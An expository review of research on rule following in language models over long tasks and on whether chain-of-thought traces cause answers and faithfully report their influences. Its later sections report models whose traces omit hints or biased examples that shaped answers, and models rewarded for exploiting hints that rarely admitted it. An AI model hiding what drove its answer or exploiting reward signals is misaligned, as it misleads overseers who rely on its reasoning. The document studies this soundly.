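Sinha and colleagues thought accuracy might have fallen because a long conversation makes every step harder, or because a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these effects, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a new total as correct if it followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong.

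Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. But as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, accuracy fell even in those large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

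Self-conditioning is better evidence against rule following than a simple fall in accuracy. The rule for the next total uses only the last total and the new number. If a model applied only that rule, a mistake made thirty turns earlier would not make it more likely to get the next addition wrong.

Qwen3 models with trained reasoning did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. It may also have mattered that the program removed their old traces from the conversation, and that their new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. That comparison is less controlled, because the old traces had to stay in the conversation, and the researchers had to write artificial ones containing errors. Showing a Gemma3 model only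 the most recent turns helped, which fits the idea that the old mistakes were causing the problem.

In another test, the model received many words at once and had to return their sum. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not reliably add more than six numbers. Reasoning models handled much longer sums. The table shows the longest sums that four leading models of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the constant accuracy per step that would produce that result.

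| Model | Numbers added | Equivalent accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could handle sums 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, although their equivalent accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

A network could add many numbers in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, where order matters. Without written reasoning, none of the models could reliably multiply even two matrices. Each multiplication involves several smaller calculations, so this failure is little evidence about how the models handle long sequences. Reasoning again greatly improved performance.

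### Finding the right rule in a list

Execution also requires finding the right rule each time. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models the complete rules of a finite-state machine, such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk", where "cat" and "desk" are states. The model received one action per turn and had to name the new state. The words were arbitrary, so general knowledge could not help.

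Two of the machines had 80 rules each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. The machine with 2 states was much harder, even though there is less to keep track of and a guess is right half the time. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a task accuracy of about 50% on the machine with 2 states and 100% on the one with 40. By the formula above, 50% over 50 steps corresponds to about 98.6% accuracy per step.

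Samiei and colleagues think the difficulty lies in finding the rule. A model has to pick one rule from all those that begin with the same state, and there are 40 of these with 40 actions but only two with two actions. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than a failure to remember the state would. If it is right, a model can fail at a long task without having trouble with the state or the idea of a transition.

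Samiei and colleagues also gave the models two actions per turn on a machine with four states and five actions. Accuracy collapsed when the models had to answer directly, and largely recovered when they could write down the state after the first action. However, the researchers report that reasoning did not prevent the collapse on more complex machines.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long execution concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks ordered by size, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple recursive method moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and then the other n − 1 on top of it. It moves each smaller stack the same way. The shortest solution has 2<sup>n</sup>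 − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than ordinary models, but their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to near zero at around eight or more disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its reasoning traces became shorter, even though it had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

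They also put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, and performance did not improve. This especially surprised them because following a given method should take much less work than discovering one.

An abrupt collapse does not by itself show that a model lacks the rule. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of completing them all. Even a constant error rate therefore looks like a collapse when we plot accuracy against the number of disks:

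| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A constant chance of error per move leads to a sharp collapse in performance, as Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) note when describing the puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They overlook this when they propose that performance should decline gradually under genuine algorithmic reasoning and abruptly under pattern matching.

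A constant error rate per move does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was almost perfect with five disks, but with ten disks its first mistake typically came around move 100. An accuracy of 99% per move would put the first mistake near move 100 on average, but the model would then fail more than a quarter of the five-disk puzzles. If each move carried the same risk, the number of disks also would not affect when the first mistake tends to happen. But the model sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with ten.

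Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different account of noise. They assume that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text and cause a wrong token once they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c<sup>2</sup>))

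where c is the length of the task. Suppose that this formula and a constant error rate both give 50% accuracy at 100 steps. At 50 steps, the constant rate gives 71% and this formula 94%. At 200 steps, they give 25% and 16%. Accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which is closer to the pattern in the Tower of Hanoi.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including list reversal. It usually fitted the results of three reasoning models well, even on some tasks where the prompt supplied the algorithm, but it failed completely in one case. They present the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. A good fit is only moderate evidence for their account of attention, since many processes could produce a curve that starts flat and then drops.

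Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it didn't want to make the answer too long. Lawsen estimated that the 64,000-token limit would allow solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but conceded that most models failed before nine. Lawsen proposed that the models cut their answers short well before they had to. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

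Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. This result shows that the models could state the rule, but not that they could follow it, just as someone can write down the procedure for long division and still make mistakes when dividing. Programs for such a famous puzzle also probably appear many times in training data. Running code can still help in practice. In *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 44 kinds of generated problem, GPT-5's overall accuracy dropped by 16.81% when it could not use tools.

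In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied to the claim that output length explains the failures by pointing out that the models made illegal moves long before running out of space. With eight disks, the first mistake came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is a good reply, because a model that merely stopped early would not have made a wrong move first. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when it always chose the most likely token, so random sampling was not the main cause either. Noise inside the network could still be a cause, because it would affect the most likely token too.

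Their result with the supplied algorithm is less convincing. If the models already knew the recursive method, as Lawsen's test suggests, supplying it would not help. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line must change sides, and again found no improvement. But their algorithm for that puzzle tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but the model has to keep track of many unfinished subtasks to carry it out. The required answer is a list of moves, without the arrangement after each one. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models went straight to this list. They therefore had to do much of the tracking without writing down the state.

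In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into smaller parts, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the arrangement it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded even with 100 pairs of people, which takes up to 200 correct moves. So the number of moves alone does not determine whether a model will fail.

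Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further by having a program keep track of the disks. The model chose one move, the program reported the new arrangement, and the model chose again. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the model wrote the whole solution at once, and the models often repeated earlier sequences of moves. Because the model still had to choose a good move from each arrangement, this repetition is better evidence of poor planning than of an inability to carry out a known rule. Su and colleagues tested only two models and ran each condition once.

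With enough outside help, a language model can complete extremely long solutions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used a separate model call for each move, discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable, and collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. Without such checks, a model would need to make at most about one error in every 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing.

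Voting greatly reduces mistakes when errors are independent. Suppose that each answer is right 99% of the time and that all wrong answers agree. If an answer is accepted once it leads by three votes, about one move in a million will be wrong, and the full solution has about a one-in-three chance of being perfect. With a lead of four votes, that chance rises to about 99%. The twenty-disk result shows that a model can make individual moves very reliably under these conditions. But the surrounding program divided the task and determined when to accept an answer, so the model did not have to carry out the whole procedure by itself.

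Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but dropped steeply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. More capable models released since then may well solve larger towers, but the number of moves grows so quickly with each added disk that a model ten times as reliable would manage only three or four more disks at the same success rate.

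### Similar cases or general rules

These experiments don't show whether a correct step came from a general rule or from similar problems in training. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* by controlling the training problems. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. These problems form a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. When the researchers trained the model on a random 70% of the grid, it solved all the remaining problems.

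Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on every problem outside a square in the middle of the grid, leaving out the 441 of about 10,000 problems in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. A model that had learned a general rule for addition should have handled the missing square easily, since the same rule applies to 50 + 50 as to 20 + 20. GPT-2 did well near the edges of the square but failed towards the center, where the nearest training examples were furthest away. The same kind of hole appeared in other places on the grid and in four other mathematical tasks, and Llama-2-7B, a larger model, had holes too. Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning. The results are strong evidence that these models did not learn ordinary addition.

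Next, they trained GPT-2 to write out the addition digit by digit. Accuracy inside the square improved greatly, but the model still failed in two triangular regions. For example, it could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second problem requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every problem with that step was inside the square left out of training. So the model could combine steps it had seen in training but could not work out a step it hadn't seen.

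Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that writing steps does not lead to rule-based reasoning, but their own definition makes the result less clear. They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can easily cover. Adding two digits and a possible carry requires just 200 such facts, and the experiment happened to remove some of them. The network may therefore have learned the general procedure for moving from column to column but only an incomplete table of sums. This would resemble the automaton that Zhang and colleagues found, which applied the same transitions throughout a sequence but stored them case by case.

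### Training models to recite the rule

Hu and colleagues suspected that worked steps leave out something important, the reason for each step. They developed rule-following fine-tuning, in which the prompt contains a short program for addition. The model learns to quote the relevant line of the program, execute it, and write the new value of every variable that changed. For instance, it might quote a line that adds two digits and the carry, then fill in the numbers.

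The models were trained on numbers with one to five digits and tested on longer ones. Llama-2-7B was 91.1% accurate on nine-digit numbers, but less than 40% accurate when trained on ordinary worked steps. GPT-3.5 was more than 95% accurate on twelve-digit numbers after training on only 100 examples. However, reciting the program also gives each value a clear label, so some of the improvement may come from the labels rather than the rule being in view.

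Hu and colleagues report that the models always selected the right line of the program, and that the remaining errors came from carrying it out incorrectly. For example, when a line called for removing the last digit from the list 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, a model would occasionally remove two digits. Such errors became more common with longer numbers. They look much more like mistakes in applying a rule than like the use of a different rule.

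A follow-up, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether practice with some rules helps with others. It first trained Qwen2.5 models to recite and apply the rules of 76 tasks, mostly programming exercises, with problems of up to 15 steps. It then fine-tuned the models on each of 12 new tasks, with problems of up to 5 steps, and tested them on up to 30. The 32-billion-parameter model lost very little accuracy even at 30 steps. Models without the first stage of training did worse on many of the tasks as the problems got longer.

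This is some evidence that the models learned a general skill of carrying out rules. The advantage also persisted on one task when the researchers replaced the program with rules in ordinary language, so the models had learned more than how to handle particular programming commands. But the first stage had already included problems of up to 15 steps in other tasks, so lengths from 6 to 15 were new only for the task being tested. The results from 16 to 30 steps are therefore the better test of generalization.

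Many failures in this study came from repeating a procedure the wrong number of times. Some models stopped too soon, and others kept going until they ran out of space. The first stage of training reduced these errors considerably. Hu and colleagues avoided tasks with difficult individual steps, such as sorting a whole list, so the results are better evidence about keeping a procedure going than about learning hard operations.

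### Does decay with length count against rule following?

A fall in accuracy on longer problems is weak evidence against rule following, since someone can follow a rule and still make mistakes. The details of the mistakes are better evidence of whether a model is following the rule.

Removing one digit too many is probably a slip, particularly if the model continues correctly from the wrong list. But if a model regularly stops a loop too soon, after about the same number of steps, its behavior fits a rule that ends there better than the rule in the prompt. Failing on sums that are far from any training example is also evidence against a general rule, because the rule for addition is the same however close a sum is to the training examples.

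A model's failures are most plausibly random errors in applying the stated rule when its accuracy per step is high and doesn't depend on irrelevant features of the problem. Models that show self-conditioning don't meet the second condition, so it is hard to explain their failures this way. The explanation is more plausible for reasoning models without this effect, although other irrelevant features could still affect their accuracy.

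Repeated sampling can help separate random errors from systematic ones, because a majority vote removes errors only if they vary between attempts. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over a Gemma3 model's answers for each running total, using about as many tokens as written reasoning would, accuracy improved only slightly. Written reasoning improved accuracy much more. The errors in the direct answers were therefore probably not just independent slips in an otherwise reliable process.

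## Whether the written steps cause the answer and report what shaped it

In the running-sum experiment, written reasoning corrected errors that a vote over direct answers did not correct, which suggests that the content of the steps can matter. Changing a step and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test of whether the answer causally depends on that step. Testing whether a trace is faithful requires other methods, because a step can cause an answer without revealing what caused the step.

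### Changing one step

An experimenter can cut off the trace for the height problem after "so Ann is taller than Cy", change those words to "so Cy is taller than Ann", and have the model continue. The model may ignore the error and write "Cy is taller than Dee, so Ann is taller than Dee". It may correct the error by writing that Ann must be taller than Cy. Or it may reason from the error.

The height problem is slightly awkward for this test because the altered step doesn't imply a new answer. If Cy is taller than both Ann and Dee, either Ann or Dee could be the taller of the two. A model that accepts the error and then guesses will therefore often still answer "yes".

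Swap problems work better. In the problem with the ball, the book and the cup, Ann ends up with the cup. Suppose we alter the line written after the second swap so that Bea still has the ball and Cy the cup, as if that swap hadn't happened. The third swap then gives Ann the ball, so a model will answer "the ball" if it works from the altered line and "the cup" if it works from the original problem.

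Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, make this distinction precise. Let q be the problem and s the written step. Let h be the rule that gives the correct step, and g the rule that turns a step into an answer. Then

stepwise reasoning: answer = g(s)

skip-step reasoning: answer = g(h(q))

When the written step is correct, a model gets the same answer whether it works from that step (stepwise reasoning) or directly from the question (skip-step reasoning), so a correct trace can't show which it does. One problem from Wang and colleagues is 2 × 9 − 19, with numbers that wrap around at 97. The written step is 18 − 19 and the answer is 96. If we change the 18 to 20, stepwise reasoning gives 1 and skip-step reasoning still gives 96. Small transformers trained on error-free examples learned to reason stepwise, although skip-step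 reasoning would have fitted those examples equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favored the simpler rule, since working from the written step takes one operation and working from the question takes two.

### Early tests on language models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning traces of a 175-billion-parameter model in several ways, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the trace short and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

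The answers depended on the traces much more for some tasks than for others. The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

How much the answers depended on the trace was only weakly related to how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, traces raised accuracy by one point, but answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except algebra. The traces probably corrected some answers and made nearly as many others wrong.

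Larger models tended to depend less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. The same was true for sums of 2 to 16 numbers, and answers to easier sums also depended less on the trace. This makes sense if a model relies on written steps mainly when it can't get the answer directly.

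Rewording the traces hardly affected accuracy, so the useful information was probably in their ordinary meaning, not in a code hidden in the choice of words.

### Injected errors in ordering problems

None of those eight sets consisted of ordering tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on problems that included several. They started with problems that Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The results for 21,238 continuations were:

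| Problems | Accuracy before edits | Error ignored | Error corrected | Error adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that as problems get harder for a model, its traces stop being decorative and start to determine the answer. This also held within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. Gemma adopted 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, which was easy for it, but 52.2% in college mathematics, where it answered only 36% of the original questions correctly.

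The distinction between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable. Another AI model sorted the continuations, and the share of right answers it counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Adopting the error is much easier to identify because it requires a wrong final answer. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the model had adopted the error.

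The ordering tasks in BIG-Bench Hard differed considerably:

| Ordering task | Continuations | Error adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Following swapped objects | 507 | 18.5% |
| Finding a free time in a schedule | 624 | 24.7% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 324 | 36.1% |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 402 | 46.5% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 345 | 60.0% |

The rise from three to seven objects fits the idea that answers depend more on the trace when problems are harder, since these problems share a format. The low figure for swap problems is unexpected, because a model should need a written record of who holds what.

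The kind of error may explain it. On BIG-Bench Hard, most of the altered steps contained a misleading statement, such as a false analogy or a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Some edits did change the state. One altered line gave Alice the wrong ball after a swap, and the model carried the mistake through to its answer. The 18.5% figure combines all these kinds of edit.

Jia and Mu made a matched comparison that shows how much this can matter. On GSM8K they had originally changed numbers and operations, so the difference between GSM8K and the other collections could have come from the kind of edit. They therefore tried both kinds on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard:

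| Edit | Adopted on GSM8K | Adopted on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Change a number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Insert a misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit had more effect on the harder problems. But on multistep arithmetic, changing a number had more than three times the effect of a misleading statement. Misleading statements had almost the same effect there as the mixed edits had on swap problems. If every edit to a swap trace changed who held what, the adoption rate might be much higher than 18.5%.

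In a statistical analysis of all the continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. These shares depend on the mix of problems. Few of the continuations came from hard arithmetic problems with changed numbers, so the kind of edit could still have a large effect on particular tasks. On two other tasks, counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions, changed numbers had slightly less effect than misleading statements.

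The figures for ordering tasks are also probably too high. The human labelers checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the scoring program had counted as adopting the error, and in 14 of them the model had given the right answer. The program had misread answers that were words or option letters, often by picking up a stray "A". In a small random sample, the adoption rate on BIG-Bench Hard was 24% by human judgment and 44% by the program's count. The human figure was still higher than the rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). Multistep arithmetic was less exposed to this problem because its answers are numbers.

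The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B, which adopted more errors overall. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model adopted far fewer, at 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. But they altered the steps it wrote after its long reasoning trace, so it may still have been able to use an intact solution in that trace. We can therefore learn little from this result about how much the model depends on the long trace.

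### What an unchanged answer shows

A model that ignores an altered step may still have used the original step. Suppose someone adds a long column of figures and writes down a running total. If we change one of the totals, they may notice that it looks wrong and add that part again. Their final sum will be right, even though they relied on every total they wrote themselves.

A model can recover from an altered step in similar ways. The problem is still in the input, so the model can work out the step again. Other lines may contain the same information. In the altered height trace, for instance, the model can still read that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cy. The model may also give an altered line less weight because the line doesn't resemble its own writing. Gemma ignored the error in 94.5% of GSM8K continuations, which shows that it could do without the altered step, but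 it may still have used the original.

Adopting an error is better evidence that a step can affect the answer, but it doesn't always mean the model reasoned from the step. When Jia and Mu inserted a confident wrong answer into Llama's solutions to GSM8K problems, Llama wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the inserted claim as its final answer. Jia and Mu counted these cases as adoption but left them out of their main figures.

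### Altering a step inside the network

Changing how the network represents a step while leaving the text alone avoids putting a visible error in the trace. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using activation patching on chains of two to six lookups. The facts had the form "the r of X is Y", with made-up names, and the model had to write each intermediate result.

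In an example with ordinary names, the prompt states that Ann's mentor is Bea, Bea's mentor is Cy and Eve's mentor is Dee. A model asked for the mentor of Ann's mentor writes "Bea" and then "Cy". The researchers also run the model on a version in which Ann's mentor is Eve. They save the network's internal values at the word "Eve" and copy them into the original run at the word "Bea". If the model now answers "Dee", it has used the content of the patched step, because a patch that merely confused the network would be unlikely to produce exactly this answer.

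For Qwen3-4B, patching produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied the same values to a random position. Changing the written word instead produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Among steps tested with both methods, 111 affected the answer only when the researchers changed the text, and 14 did so only under patching.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing a written step overstates how much the answer depends on it, because the model may be reacting to the inconsistency the edit creates. The overstatement was largest for chains of two lookups, at about 20 points, and fell to about 7 points for chains of six.

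Some of the gap may come from limits of patching. Even patching the original fact in the prompt, which should affect everything that follows from it, produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, compared with 88.2% for edited text. The researchers also applied the main patch at the eighth of the network's 36 layers, so earlier layers could still read the original word. The two figures are best taken as a rough range, and both indicate that Qwen3-4B usually depended on its written steps in this task.

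The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps, and the effect of patching fell from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six. This appears to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that dependence grows with difficulty, but the results may differ because the studies measured dependence differently. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer after an edit, including mistakes a weak model might make on a hard problem anyway. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only the answer that the altered step implied.

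### Edited checklists and program traces

Some systems have a model fill in a checklist or write a query before it gives a decision, partly so that a person can correct this intermediate result. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's decision then matches the corrected result. The study used 12 models and four kinds of intermediate result: grading rubrics, answers to fact-checking questions, queries on tables, and line-by-line records of a running program. In each case, a fixed rule determines the correct decision from the intermediate result, so there is only one correct decision after each edit.

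The program records are the closest to ordering tasks because they track how variables change from step to step. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, gave an output that matched its own record 74% of the time. After the researchers edited the record, its output matched both versions in only 16% of cases. The model could still read the program and its input, so it could work out the output without the record.

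Grading rubrics had more influence. To get the score, a model has to add up the points for the items that the rubric marks as true. The same Qwen model was consistent with its own rubric 83% of the time, and with both the original and the edited rubric 70% of the time. This contrast suggests that models use a written intermediate result more when they can't easily get the answer without it.

A model may be right to ignore an edit that contradicts the problem. If the program sets a variable to 3 and the edited record gives it as 7, a model that returns the program's true output has arguably done the task correctly. Somov and colleagues also tried edits that avoid this conflict by replacing a wrong intermediate result with the right one. Models usually followed these corrections less often than they followed edits that introduced errors. However, the researchers could correct only results that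 the model had originally got wrong, so these problems were probably harder.

Models could also fail because they had trouble applying the rule that turns the checklist into a decision. When an external tool applied the rule and the model only had to pass on the checklist's edited contents, most of the inconsistency disappeared. The models could therefore read the edits but did not reliably base their own decisions on them. Firmer instructions helped only a little.

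### When the answer settles

A late edit may not affect the answer. Across all of Jia and Mu's problems, Gemma adopted 33.5% of the errors placed a quarter of the way through the trace, 27.4% of those placed halfway through and 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through. Early errors have more later steps to affect, which explains part of the difference. The model may also have settled on an answer before it reached the later steps.

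Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the point during reasoning when a model commits to a move. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a small grid world, moving one square at a time. The researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning before each move and made it choose left, right, up or down. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move stayed the same for the rest of that reasoning.

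The model's preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through the trace. In the 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens before the announcement. A reader would therefore think the model was still deciding after its preference had settled.

The earlier part of the trace probably contributed to the choice, since the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Inserting reasoning text from another decision could strongly redirect the choice. Changing the model's internal values had much less effect, even where a probe could read the relevant information. So a model can commit to a move early and still depend on what it has written up to that point.

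Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured changes in confidence, which can reveal effects too small to change the answer. They corrupted one step, removed the later ones and measured the model's preference for the right answer over the best alternative. Their score is

100 × (M<sub>clean</sub> − M<sub>corrupt</sub>) / |M<sub>clean</sub>|

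where M is the size of this preference. A score of 100 means that the corruption wiped out the preference, and a negative score means that it made the preference stronger. The problems involved nested brackets, chains of logical statements and arithmetic. Corruption generally had its greatest effect 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, and later steps mattered little.

On the logic problems, the average scores were 84 for Llama-3.1-8B, 21 for a DeepSeek model and −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma answered 99% of these problems correctly, but on average it was more confident after the researchers corrupted its trace, so it evidently didn't depend on the steps they corrupted. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because removing the later steps may itself have changed the model's confidence.

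Gemma solved none of the bracket problems, which require tracking which brackets are still open, when it wrote out its steps. But a probe could read the number of open brackets from its internal values 82% of the time. The network therefore had information about the open brackets that it didn't turn into a correct answer.

### Influences that traces leave out

Step-editing tests can't detect an influence that never appears in the trace. To find such influences, researchers add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the trace mentions it.

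In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used tasks from BIG-Bench Hard to test whether a model's written steps include what shaped its answer. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes one version in which the correct option in the prompt's examples was always (A). The models' answers shifted towards (A), but the models gave other reasons in their written steps.

Suppose a model sees such examples and then gets our swap problem, with the ball as option (A) and the cup as option (C). It might leave out the second swap, conclude that Ann holds the ball, and choose (A). The trace would look like ordinary state tracking with one careless mistake, and it wouldn't show that the pattern in the examples had made that mistake more likely.

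Reasoning models do better on this kind of test, but the results vary widely. In the best-known experiment, published in 2025 and summarized in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. In a separate experiment, models rewarded for exploiting hints during reinforcement learning acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

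*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for the corresponding DeepSeek model without trained reasoning. In the other experiment, the rate for R1 was 39%, so these rates seem to depend on the cues and on what counts as acknowledging them.

Young's own tests covered 12 reasoning models with public weights, 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

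A keyword search found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces, but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. Someone who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that appears in the trace.

Most of these questions test knowledge of school and university subjects, so the rates may not carry over to ordering tasks. Young describes a study of logic puzzles, which are closer to ordering tasks. Thomas Cornish and Anna Rogers gave 445 puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The use of a helpful hint could be particularly hard to detect on a swap problem, because the model could take the answer from the hint and still write a valid trace.

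### Contradictory comparisons

Researchers can also find influences that the written steps omit without adding a hint. If X is larger than Y, then Y is not larger than X, so a model that applies this rule should give opposite answers when the two items are swapped. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 leading models and one model without instruction tuning on 4,834 such pairs of questions, on topics such as the release dates of films and the positions of places. The models answered each question ten times with written reasoning.

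In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, but wrote that the comparison makes no real sense for places on different continents. In a larger sample of 200 responses per question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

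Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, questions of that type had to show an overall lean towards yes or no, and the less accurate question had to be the one whose right answer went against this lean. These conditions rule out most contradictions that arise from random variation. The rates for six of the models were:

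| Model | Trained to reason | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | Yes | 0.04% |

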